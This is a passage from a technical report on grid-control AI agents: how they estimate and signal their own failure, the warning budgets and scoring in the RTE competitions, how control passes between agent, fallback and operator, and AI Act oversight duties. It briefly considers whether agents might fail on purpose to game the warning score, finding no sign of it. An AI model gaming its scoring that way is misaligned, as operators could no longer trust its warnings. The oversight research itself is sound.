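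AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, a software release from the project, combines an uncertainty estimate with a failure predictor. It looks an hour ahead on a simulated grid of 36 substations and predicts whether the agent would fail if a particular line disconnected. For aleatoric uncertainty, it estimates the likely error in its forecasts of demand and generation. For epistemic uncertainty, it trains a second network to imitate the agent and to report how much evidence supports each action:

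u = K ÷ (α₁ + α₂ + … + αK)

The uncertainty *u* is *K*, the number of possible actions, divided by the sum of the α values, where each α is 1 plus the evidence for that action. With ten actions and no evidence, *u* is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. With 90 units of evidence in total, *u* falls to 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. This method needs only one network, but the network can wrongly output strong evidence in an unfamiliar situation, because its outputs there are as unchecked as the agent's own.

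A classifier combines both uncertainties with the state of the grid. Language models then write a simple rule for each monitored line, and the software translates it into English for operators. One example predicts failure if the highest line loading is at least 74% and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.79. An operator can check such a rule quickly, but the translation can be wrong. In another example from AINETUS, the code requires an epistemic uncertainty of at least 0.79, but the English version gives at most 0.79. An operator who relied on the English version would expect the agent to fail in familiar situations.

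The release gives no accuracy figures, but its live test includes a promising answer to the base-rate problem. When a rule predicts a failure, the software simulates the loss of the line and issues an alert only if the simulated grid also fails. Suppose this check let through every true warning in the table above and 1% of the false ones. False warnings would fall from 37 a day to about one every three days, and 40% of the remaining warnings would be right. The gain would be smaller if the predictor, which was trained on the simulator, shared its errors.

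## When and how an agent should warn the operator

Once a learned agent can estimate how likely it is to fail, its designers have to decide when that estimate justifies a warning. A warning sent too late gives the operator no time to act, but operators learn to ignore warnings that are often false. The largest public test of this choice is a competition for agents that run a simulated grid.

### The 2021 competition

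The French grid operator RTE has organised the "Learning to run a power network" competitions. By 2021, the agents had improved a great deal but still failed in some scenarios. Marot (2022) concluded in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that operators would not trust an agent that could only act alone. The 2021 round, "Learning to run a power network with trust", therefore also scored agents on whether they warned an operator before they failed.

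The round attracted 100 participants. Their agents ran a grid of 36 substations and 59 lines through 24 scenarios, each covering a week in five-minute steps. About once a day, a simulated attacker disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. An agent failed if any consumers lost power. When it sent a warning, it also had to indicate which of three areas the trouble would come from.

#### The attention budget

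Marot and colleagues wanted to discourage agents from warning all the time, so they gave each agent an attention budget that represents how much of the operator's attention is available. At each step, the budget changes like this:

after a warning: new budget = budget − 1

otherwise: new budget = budget + 1.5 ÷ 288, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. An agent can warn only if it has at least 1 left. Suppose it starts with a full budget and sends three warnings during a storm between five and six in the evening. It then cannot warn the operator again for about 16 hours, until ten the next morning.

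#### How the score works

The total score combines two parts:

total = 0.3 × warning score + 0.7 × operating score

The operating score reflects the cost of running the grid, including any blackout. The warning score is 100 if the agent gets through the week and −200 if it fails without a valid warning. A valid warning comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues reasoned that a later warning leaves the operator too little time to study the problem properly, and that an earlier one is not selective enough. They chose 35 minutes as the ideal because it allows enough time for that study.

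For a valid warning sent *t* minutes before the failure, they print this formula:

score = 100 × (1 − |t − 35| ÷ 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. However, the results they report fit a different formula, in which the time term is squared:

score = 100 × (1 − ((t − 35) ÷ 25)²) × area factor

In one December scenario, the runner-up warned 40 minutes before it failed and got the area wrong. The warning was 5 minutes from the ideal time, and (5 ÷ 25)² = 0.04, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.04) × ⅔ = 64, which matches the published result. The printed formula would give 53. All nine valid warnings by the two best agents fit the squared version with an area factor of exactly two thirds.

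RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* supports this reading. It contains a public version of the reward for training agents in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator, and this version squares the time term. However, it halves the score for a wrong area, while the competition's scoring reduces it by a third.

The difference matters when training an agent on this score, because the squared version penalizes small timing errors much less.

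| Minutes before failure | Right area, squared | Wrong area, squared | Right area, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| 20 | 64 | 43 | 40 |
| 35 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| 40 | 96 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 64 | 43 | 40 |

The score drops sharply for warnings given less than 15 minutes ahead. A warning exactly ten minutes ahead scored −200, the same as no warning. For a real operator, the value of the extra five minutes depends on how long the remedy takes. In the earlier example, reconfiguring the substation took nine minutes, so a ten-minute warning would have been just enough. Changing a power station's output took 17 minutes, so even a 15-minute warning would have been too late.

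#### What the best agents did

The winner and the runner-up each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Warning score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
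| Share of time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |

The warning score is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent also earns 100 points for each week it doesn't fail. An agent that survived 16 weeks and never warned would score (16 × 100 − 8 × 200) ÷ 24 = 0, so the winner's score of 52 is roughly what its warnings added. Those 52 points also account for nearly two thirds of its lead over the runner-up.

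The agents did give warnings before the seven failures that lacked a valid one. In six of them, the agent warned ten minutes before the end, usually because the grid collapsed soon after the attacker disconnected an important line. In the seventh, the failure described earlier in which the agent moved the grid far from its usual arrangement, the runner-up warned 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget. An operator would have received no further warning during that hour, when one was most needed.

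The agents were much worse at identifying where the trouble was. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid warnings earned full credit for naming the right area, while guessing among the three areas should have produced about three correct answers. An operator who trusted the area named in a warning would often have started by looking at the wrong part of the grid.

Most of the warnings were also not followed by a failure. The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day, which comes to about 80 over the roughly 132 days it ran the grid, and five of its failures had a valid warning. Some of the other warnings may have been repeats or preceded trouble that the agent then fixed. Even so, this is far fewer false warnings than the 37 a day in the base-rate example, and an operator could probably look into all of them.

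The winning agent used a neural network to predict how its actions would change the line loadings, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best ones. If it found a sequence that would relieve an overload, it did not warn. The runner-up used rules to respond to overloaded and disconnected lines, and a learned model to estimate how appropriate a warning would be. It used up its budget faster because it often warned about overloads that it could have dealt with.

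Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last warning close to the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues think the agents would have sent another if they had had the budget. The researchers found no sign that either agent had deliberately failed at a convenient moment to improve its warning score.

#### Simple rules suit an agent that does nothing

Marot and colleagues also tested how well simple warning rules work. Their first rule sends a warning when one line is disconnected and another is overloaded. They added it to two agents, one that never acts and one that uses extensive simulation to choose its actions. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

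Under the second rule, the agent also simulates the loss of each line the attacker might target. It warns the operator if the resulting overload would exceed a threshold, unless it has warned recently.

| Failures with a valid warning, out of 24 | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that never acts | 14 | 21 |
| Agent that chooses actions by simulation | 10 | 13 |

If nobody acts, an overload on a weakened grid usually leads to failure, so the state of the grid is enough to predict failure. A capable agent fixes many of those overloads, but the rules still send a warning for each one. This uses up the warning budget, and the rules also miss the more complicated situations in which the agent does fail. The better an agent is, the less its failures resemble ordinary grid trouble, so warnings for a capable agent have to depend on what the agent can still do, as the winner's did.

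#### What the budget leaves out

In place of a human operator, the competition used an attention budget whose values the organisers chose. Every warning uses the same amount of the budget, whether it takes ten seconds to dismiss or an hour to investigate, and whether it comes on a quiet night or during an alarm flood. The simulated operator also never acts on the warnings. The results therefore show that agents can learn to ration their warnings, but not whether 1.5 a day is the right number or how many of the failures a warned operator could have prevented.

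A warning budget should also be set per operator, not per agent. If five agents in one control room each had a budget of 1.5 warnings a day, together they could send the operator 7.5 a day, possibly all in the same hour.

The budget works well for training and comparing agents because it discourages needless warnings, but it would be dangerous as a hard limit in a control room. An agent that has warned three times and now predicts a collapse should be able to warn a fourth time. A company could let the agent exceed its budget and treat each case as a fault to investigate afterwards.

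### How later competitions changed the design

The 2022 round dropped warnings. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) describes a score based only on energy losses, the cost of the agent's actions and the cost of blackouts. The round added difficulty with a larger grid that had almost no fossil fuel generation. A separate competition reused the same simulated grid the following year, according to TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023).

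Warnings returned in another 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Paris region. Agents now warned that they might not cope if a particular line disconnected, rather than predicting when they would fail. The attacker was also stronger. According to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, it could disconnect three lines at once, one in each area of the grid, and agents could use forecasts to look an hour ahead.

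This change addresses the main cause of late warnings in 2021, because an agent can work out whether it would survive an attack without predicting one. Grid operators already reason this way when they routinely check whether the grid could withstand the loss of any single element.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default values of a reward for training agents to warn operators. The software scores a warning about a line only if the attacker disconnects that line, and it bases the score on the hour after the disconnection.

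| | Grid fails within an hour | Grid survives the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had warned about the line | +2 | −1 |
| Agent had not warned | −10 | +1 |

These values imply a threshold. If *q* is the probability that losing the line would lead to failure within the hour, the expected rewards are

with a warning: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

without a warning: −10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q

Warning is better when 3*q* − 1 > 1 − 11*q*, or when *q* is above 1/7 (about 14%). An agent that had learned this reward perfectly would warn about a line even if it expected to survive the loss almost six times out of seven.

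The same calculation works for any control room that can estimate the cost of its errors. The threshold is the cost of a needless warning divided by the combined cost of a needless warning and a missed failure. Here those costs are 2 and 12, the gaps between the right and wrong choice in each column, so the threshold is 2 ÷ 14, again 1 in 7. A company that considered a missed failure 99 times as bad as a needless warning should set the threshold at 1%.

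A drawback for operators is that the software doesn't score warnings about lines that stay connected. The attacker could target 22 lines, so an agent could keep many warnings on the screen at the same time and lose points for only a few.

RTE (2023) weighted the competition's total score 60% on operation, 25% on warnings and 15% on the use of renewable energy. The published results come from the winner, the French software company Artelys.

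| | Total | Operation | Renewables | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys won the competition because of its score for warnings. Without that score, and with the other two weights scaled up to fill the gap, the second team would have led Artelys by 69.2 to 66.2. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) doesn't describe how its agent chose its warnings, but it calls the design of the operator's interface probably the most crucial work left to do before such agents can enter a control room.

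The 2021 and 2023 warning scores are not comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. No operator received any of the warnings in either year.

### False warnings and missed failures

Designers have to turn to other fields for evidence on how people respond to warnings. *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people depend on a warning system. Compliance is responding when the system warns, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false warnings should reduce compliance, so operators respond late or not at all. Missed failures should reduce reliance, so operators check the plant more often themselves.

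Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid that often missed faults seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. An aid that gave many false warnings reduced both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more than the aid that missed faults. One likely reason is that people notice every false warning, since each one interrupts them, but may never find out about a miss.

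For a grid company, a missed warning is usually a worse error than a false one, because a miss can end in a blackout and a false warning usually wastes a few minutes. But the warning threshold also has to account for how false warnings affect operators. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent fails ten times a year. With a low threshold, it warns before nine of those failures, but it also gives so many false warnings that operators respond in time to only 60% of the true ones and catch 5.4 failures a year. With a higher threshold, it warns before only seven failures, but operators respond in time to 90% of those warnings and catch 6.3.

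Frequent false alerts do not always lead professionals to ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied records of alerts from live air traffic control that warned when two aircraft were getting too close. Almost half were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and showed no sign of ignoring true ones. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

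Air traffic controllers can see both aircraft on their screens and judge within seconds whether an alert is right. Grid operators could do the same with a warning that line 14 will overload if line 9 disconnects, by simulating the disconnection. They can't check a warning that only reports the agent's low confidence. If being able to check alerts easily protected the controllers, a warning should always give a reason that the operator can test.

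An agent's misses make an operator who has been watching passively trust its silence less, so the operator checks the raw readings more often. This takes effort, but it also keeps the operator aware of what the system is doing. That benefit is not a reason to design an agent to miss more events.

### Graded warnings

A yes-or-no warning gives the operator the same signal for a 15% chance of failure as for a 95% chance. A graded warning has two or more levels, so the operator can respond differently to each.

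Suppose an agent sends 100 warnings, of which 20 are right. If all the warnings look the same, each has a 20% chance of being right, and the operator has to investigate all of them or risk missing a real failure. Now suppose the agent uses its estimates to mark 20 of the warnings as urgent, and 14 of those are right. An urgent warning then has a 70% chance of being right and deserves an immediate response. The other 80 include six real failures, so they are worth checking when the operator has time. Grading the warnings this way doesn't require better predictions, because it uses information the agent already has but a yes-or-no warning leaves out.

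Experiments support using warnings that convey how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, gave people a tracking task and a monitoring task to do together. Signals that conveyed this likelihood through colour or synthetic speech could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to the load on attention. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded signals with yes-or-no ones. People trusted the graded signals more, responded to them more consistently and did better at both the monitoring task and the other task they were doing at the same time.

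The same study varied whether people could check the signals against raw data. Checking improved monitoring in both groups, but only the people with yes-or-no signals then did worse at the other task, presumably because they spent so much time checking. This is a strong argument for giving graded signals to an operator in the middle of a disturbance.

The gain from graded warnings depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. If the agent is confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, it may give its most serious failures the lowest grade, which operators will have learned can wait. A sensible precaution is to raise the grade when epistemic uncertainty is high, even if the predicted chance of failure is low.

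Urgency also depends on how soon a failure could happen, not only on how likely it is. A 30% chance of failure in 12 minutes needs attention sooner than a 90% chance in three hours. A grade for control rooms should therefore combine likelihood and timing. The highest level could mean that the operator must begin now for the slowest useful remedy to work in time. In the substation example, that moment comes 17 minutes before the line disconnects, because a power station needs that long to help.

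### Numbers, words and colours

Words are an unreliable way to express a probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied how people read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which define "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Many readers took it to mean a much lower probability. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. In a control room, a warning that failure is "likely" could lead one operator to act immediately and another to wait.

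A number gives the operator precise information only if they know what it measures. An epistemic uncertainty of 0.79, the threshold in one of the rules described earlier, means nothing to an operator who doesn't know the scale. A frequency, such as "the agent failed in 3 of 10 similar simulations", is easier to use. However, the software can provide one only if it has run enough similar cases, and the figure will be misleading if the present situation resembles none of them.

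Colours and shapes are quick to read. In *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) had people judge whether objects on a screen were friendly or hostile. People who saw the uncertainty only as blurred icons did at least as well as those who had other formats, including ones with numbers. But people can tell apart only a few colours or degrees of blur at a glance, and control rooms already use red and amber for alarms. An agent that used the same colours for its own uncertainty could lead an operator to look for a fault in the plant.

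For a handover under time pressure, it is probably best to show the grade as a coloured or shaped symbol and the deadline as a number. Operators can act on "12 minutes" without interpreting it, and they can look up the exact probability if they have time. This recommendation is an inference from the strengths of each format, because none of the three studies set people a deadline in a control room.

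### A constant display or an interruption

Marot and colleagues distinguish a passive approach, in which the agent shows a confidence level with every action, from an active one, in which it signals when its confidence is low. They expect the two approaches to affect trust differently, even though the information is the same. Their competition used the active approach.

The passive approach has done well in simulators. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which 30 pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their response when it wasn't working,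 which is the opposite of automation bias.

Driving studies support the same conclusion but also show drawbacks. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who could see how well the car was coping took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment in which an uncertainty display led to safer takeovers but increased workload and made people worse at their other task, because they had to keep looking at the display.

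A control room operator may have a dozen screens to watch, so a confidence value in the corner of one is easy to overlook, and an operator in an alarm flood won't look at it. An operator who has drifted out of the loop needs a warning that interrupts, because it gets through even when they aren't looking. But the interruption gives them no time to prepare and may make them lose their place in another task.

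The constant display also makes an agent's silence easier to interpret, because a confidence value that changes with the load on the grid shows that the software is still running. Operators may overlook a value that has stopped changing, as they apparently did with FirstEnergy's chart recorders, so the software should also raise an ordinary alarm when the value freezes.

A constant display and interruptions work best together. The display changes as the risk grows, so an attentive operator can start assessing the situation before there is a deadline. Predictions are least certain at this stage, so a quiet signal is appropriate. If the risk keeps rising, the agent interrupts while there is still time for the slowest useful remedy, and gives a reason the operator can check. Operators who have been following the display will understand the interruption faster, but it also reaches those who haven't.

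Some of the software that could support this combination already exists. In *AINETUS*, Bessa describes an interface from the AI4REALNET project that shows operators a live view of the grid, notifications about risks and suggestions they can adopt. The project planned to connect it to the failure predictor and the agents on a machine at RTE in April 2026. Researchers could then replace the 2021 competition's model of operator attention with measurements of real operators, starting with how long they take to deal with each warning.

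## Who decides that control passes, and to whom

Designers have to choose in advance who controls the plant while the operator reads a warning that the agent may be about to fail. They could let only the operator transfer control, or let the agent return it to the operator when its estimated risk of failure gets too high. They could also make the agent keep acting until the operator confirms taking over, or send control to a fallback controller first. The table compares these four rules on an overload that operators have 30 minutes to clear and on a voltage failure that is over in seconds.

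| Rule | Overload, 30 minutes to spare | Voltage failure within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the operator moves control | Works if the operator responds to the warning | Nobody decides in time, so the agent stays in control |
| The agent may give control back | Works, but nothing manages the grid while the operator gets oriented | Nothing manages the grid at all |
| The agent acts until the operator confirms | Works, unless the failing agent makes things worse in the meantime | The agent stays in control throughout |
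| A fallback controller takes over first | Works, and the operator has time to think | Can work, if engineers built the fallback for this kind of failure |

With 30 minutes' warning, any of the rules can work. In the earlier example, relieving the line took 9 minutes from the warning using a substation and 17 using a power station, so an operator could leave the warning unanswered for 13 minutes and still have both remedies. The rules differ in what happens to the grid while the warning goes unanswered.

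If the agent simply withdraws, the grid has no controller until the operator understands the situation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues face this problem in the most automated of their three ways of sharing control, in which the AI runs whole functions and the operator only directs them. They want the system to fall back after a fault to lower levels of automation, where people can intervene in detail. That is reasonable when operators have half an hour to spare, but it gives the most work to operators who are used to only directing the AI.

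Making the agent wait for confirmation before it hands over prevents a gap in control, but it leaves the agent in charge just after it has warned that it may not cope. Designers could limit the agent to small, reversible actions after the warning. They also have to decide what counts as confirmation. A click shows only that the operator noticed the warning, so requiring the operator to select the overloaded line on the diagram would be safer. If nobody has confirmed after 13 minutes, the software could call a second person, because there will soon be too little time for the slower remedy.

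### Twenty-six seconds in Spain

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025. No learned agent was involved, but the timeline shows how little a person can do once a fast failure has begun. Most of the timeline comes from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides in which ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, presented the official investigation. The last row comes from the panel's earlier factual report, as quoted by the trade outlet Enlit.

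| Time | Event | Seconds since the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |
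| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses | 26 |

The voltage was too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, which lowers the voltage, but generators disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

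The earlier substation example allowed 30 seconds just for noticing a warning, but the whole cascade in Spain took 26 seconds. If an agent had handed control back to an operator at 12:32:57, the operator would still have been turning to the right screen when the power failed.

People had been able to act before that. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the voltage began to vary more from about 09:00, and the variations became significant after 10:30. Power then oscillated across the grid at 12:03 and again between 12:19 and 12:22. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure, but this reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

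Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Spanish operators connect and disconnect them by hand, and had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and that manual switching was too slow to bring in the rest. According to pv magazine, the operators also could not see the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing in real time.

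One fallback, the automatic schemes that disconnect consumers in an emergency, did activate in Spain and Portugal. These schemes are meant for a shortage of generation, and they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting consumers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A fallback controller can therefore respond within seconds and still fail if its designers planned for a different emergency.

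According to Enlit, the final report discusses automatically activating reactors that were available but unused. This would probably have helped, but it might not have prevented the blackout, because the panel found many interacting causes. For a failure this fast, people have to exercise their authority beforehand, by choosing the automatic settings and keeping enough equipment in reserve. An agent could have helped them most by warning at 12:25 that the voltage was rising and two fifths of the reactors were disconnected.

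### Replacing the agent

In Zhang's design, an optimiser takes over when the agent's epistemic uncertainty crosses a threshold, which avoids a sudden handover to a person. At a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the optimiser removed most of the excess constraint cost in critical states and closed 90.7% of the gap in reward between the agent and the reference policy. In those states, it was therefore both cheaper to run and safer than the agent.

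The optimiser optimises only for the current time step, whereas the agent learned to earn reward over a whole day. The optimiser could, for instance, empty a battery in the afternoon even though the network will need it in the evening. Each simulation step lasts an hour, so engineers would have to shorten it for this design to suit the 30-minute overload. A collapse like the Spanish one would need separate, much faster protection.

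Control returns to the agent as soon as its uncertainty score drops below the threshold that triggered the fallback. If the score hovers near that threshold, the two controllers could alternate every hour, and an operator who looks away might not know which one is running. The definition of an alarm flood avoids a similar problem by using different thresholds for the start and the end. Zhang's switch could likewise return control only when the score has fallen well below the fallback threshold.

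Zhang's simulation has no operator, but a real network would need one. People would have to choose the tolerated miss rate, track which controller is running, and investigate when the fallback runs for days. They would also have to step in if the optimiser found no settings that satisfy all the limits. That would still be a sudden handover, and a harder one because two controllers would already have failed.

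### Restraining the agent

The other approach leaves the agent in charge but checks each of its actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a fixed safety layer between a learned agent and a simulated grid. The layer simulates the effect of each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the layer blocks the action, and the grid gets no action at that step. The check involves no learning, so it works the same way in situations unlike the agent's training.

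The agent could only disconnect one line or do nothing. Malik compared a plain agent with a two-level one, whose upper level chooses a goal for the topology. On the small grid, the tests began with a forced line outage. Runs lasted up to 200 steps.

| Grid and agent | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, plain agent | 50 | 121% | none possible |
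| Small grid, plain agent with safety layer | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid, two-level agent with safety layer | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, plain agent | 200 | 88% | none possible |
| Large grid, two-level agent | 200 | 98% | none possible |
| Large grid, two-level agent with safety layer | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the safety layer tripled the plain agent's survival, but line loading still peaked at an average of 114%, above the limit. Blocking a bad action guarantees safety only if doing nothing is safe, and it often isn't on a grid that has just lost a line. Malik presents the layer as guaranteeing safety whatever the agent does, which doesn't hold in those cases.

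The two-level agent survived every step on the small grid, but the layer blocked only one of its actions in every four runs. Malik doesn't report how this agent did there without the layer, so it may have survived mostly without the layer's help. On the large grid, the plain agent also survived all 200 steps without the layer, so the test was too easy to show a benefit. At five minutes a step, 200 steps is less than 17 hours, whereas the grid competitions described earlier ran for whole weeks.

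This layer would not have helped in Spain, because it checks how heavily lines are loaded, and lightly loaded lines were part of the problem there. Engineers could add a voltage check, but every such layer covers only the limits that somebody thought to include.

Blocked actions also leave work for the operator. With the plain agent, the layer blocked an action about every 33 minutes of simulated time. Each time, the agent's response never reached the grid, so a person may have to find a better one. A sudden rise in blocked actions could serve as a warning that the agent's proposals no longer suit the grid, and it needs no estimate of uncertainty. Combining the two designs would leave the operator with less to do, because when the safety layer blocks an action, an optimiser like Zhang's could look for a safe alternative before anyone is interrupted.

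### How the operator's part changes with the time available

TenneT's designers instead kept the decision with the operator at every stage and varied how much of the analysis the software does. Koster and colleagues designed a pattern of interaction for each of three timeframes, based on the principle that forecast uncertainty falls as time pressure rises.

| | Day ahead | Intraday | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
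| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Aim | Families of plans for different weather | A set of staggered plans | One plan that works now |
| Software | Tests strategies against several forecasts | Optimises around choices the operator has fixed | Runs a fast, narrow search |
| Operator | Compares scenarios and may decide to wait | Weighs cost against risk | Sets the limits of the search and picks a plan |

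In the day-ahead example, the software shows four forecasts that all predict congestion, but differ in where it occurs and how severe it is. The operator picks the two that matter, asks for strategies for each, and has the software test each strategy against the other forecast. One strategy works for both. With hours left, the operator decides to wait and see whether it still works as the forecasts improve.

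Intraday, the operator notices that one substation arrangement appears in most of the good strategies. They fix that substation, have the software optimise a second one around it, and repeat until the plan covers the remaining uncertainty. They also set the software to keep recalculating and to alert them if conditions exceed the plan's limits. This is a useful way to allocate authority because the operator decides at a calm moment what will justify an interruption later.

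During real-time operation, the software signals how urgent the problem is after an unplanned outage. The operator starts from existing plans, which cover the loss of any single element, and requests a quick check of what would happen if a second element failed. This search takes up to five minutes, which leaves plenty of time in the 30-minute overload, but the collapse in Spain took less than 30 seconds.

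The principle holds for forecasts, since tonight's wind is easier to predict at six than at noon, but it doesn't hold for every kind of uncertainty. After an unexpected fault, operators may know less about the state of the grid than they did an hour earlier, just when they have the least time. The Spanish operators were in this position when the voltage was rising and they had no display of the missing reactive power. The real-time pattern assumes that the software has clearly identified the congestion, so it needs a variant for cases when neither the operator nor the software can identify the problem. In those cases, a safe holding action would be a better first step than an optimised plan.

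These patterns are designs that operators have not yet used in a real disturbance. They come from the thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, in which Koster (2025) aims to keep operators in control of safety-critical decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would let GridOptions go beyond advice only after it has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain.

### Taking control from a struggling operator

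Control can also pass the other way, with the agent offering to take over when the operator is about to fail. Abbas and colleagues, who worked on the formaldehyde plant experiment, consider this case. They trained a statistical model on the simulator's logs, including process readings, alarms and the operator's actions, such as how many procedures they had opened. The model uses these records to infer which of three hidden states applies, one of which corresponds to operators who went on to fail. In the alarm overload scenario, it predicted that state with 95.8% accuracy, and in the examples shown, the prediction came well before the failure.

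There are good reasons to let an agent offer to take control. Overloaded operators often don't know how badly they are doing, and a colleague who steps in can save the plant. An agent can adjust a cooling valve every second even while 40 other alarms are sounding. Plants already use interlocks that shut down a reactor without an operator's approval, and a takeover that keeps the reactor running safely is a less drastic step.

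The model's 95.8% accuracy is less convincing than it seems. That figure equals 46 correct out of 48, so it may be a count of participants, and Abbas and colleagues don't describe testing the model on people whose logs they hadn't used to build it. Failure would also be much rarer among trained operators. Suppose they fail in 20 of 1,000 disturbances, and the model is right 95.8% of the time both for those who fail and for those who cope. It would flag 19 of the 20 failures but also 41 people who were coping, so about two thirds of the offers would interrupt someone who was coping.

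A prediction that the operator will fail also does not show that the agent will succeed. The disturbances that overwhelm people tend to be unusual, and learned agents are least reliable in unusual conditions. In the overload scenario, only somebody at the equipment could repair the fault, so the agent could at best have kept the reactor cool in the meantime. Software should therefore make the offer only when it predicts that the operator will fail and when the agent's epistemic uncertainty is low.

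Abbas and colleagues let the agent take over only after the operator confirms. This protects the operator's authority, but an operator in the middle of an alarm flood may not see the offer, or may accept it without thinking. Removing the need for consent would solve that but create a worse problem, because an operator halfway through the right remedy could lose control to an agent that has no information about what they had started. The researchers have not yet tried either version with people.

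They also suggest sending the prediction to a supervisor, who could reassign work or help in person. A supervisor has more attention to spare and can ask the operator what is going on. But this would tell the operator's boss about their mental state, which the researchers recognise as an ethical problem, and operators might start changing their behaviour to influence the model's predictions.

In the most promising version, the agent takes over only some tasks. Abbas and colleagues note that the agent could determine which parts of the process to automate and which to leave to the operator. In the overload, it could offer to hold the reactor's temperature while the operator, still in charge of the plant, dealt with everything else. Crews could agree on a short list of such tasks in advance and practise accepting and cancelling them, so that accepting an offer would take one familiar action.

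### Who is answerable

The rule for passing control affects who is held responsible after a failure. It would be unfair to blame an operator for not acting during 26 seconds in which no one could have acted. The people who chose the automatic settings, or who decided to switch reactors by hand, had far more influence. The European panel stated that its report does not assign liability, which is a matter for the authorities in each country.

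The main rule for AI systems in the EU is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and use a button or similar procedure to stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

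An agent that only gives advice is simple to stop, but when an agent is in closed-loop control, something else usually has to take over for the halt to be safe. Article 14 therefore comes close to requiring a fallback controller. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an agent can still act within seconds as long as people can monitor it and switch it off. However, a stop button is of little use if operators feel they have to phone and ask before pressing it, as those at Yokkaichi did.

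The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An agent that switches lines to prevent a blackout probably qualifies, but a tool that only suggests cheaper plans may not. An agent running a distillation column in a rubber plant falls outside this category, though other parts of the Act could still cover it. The digital omnibus amendments move the start date of the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

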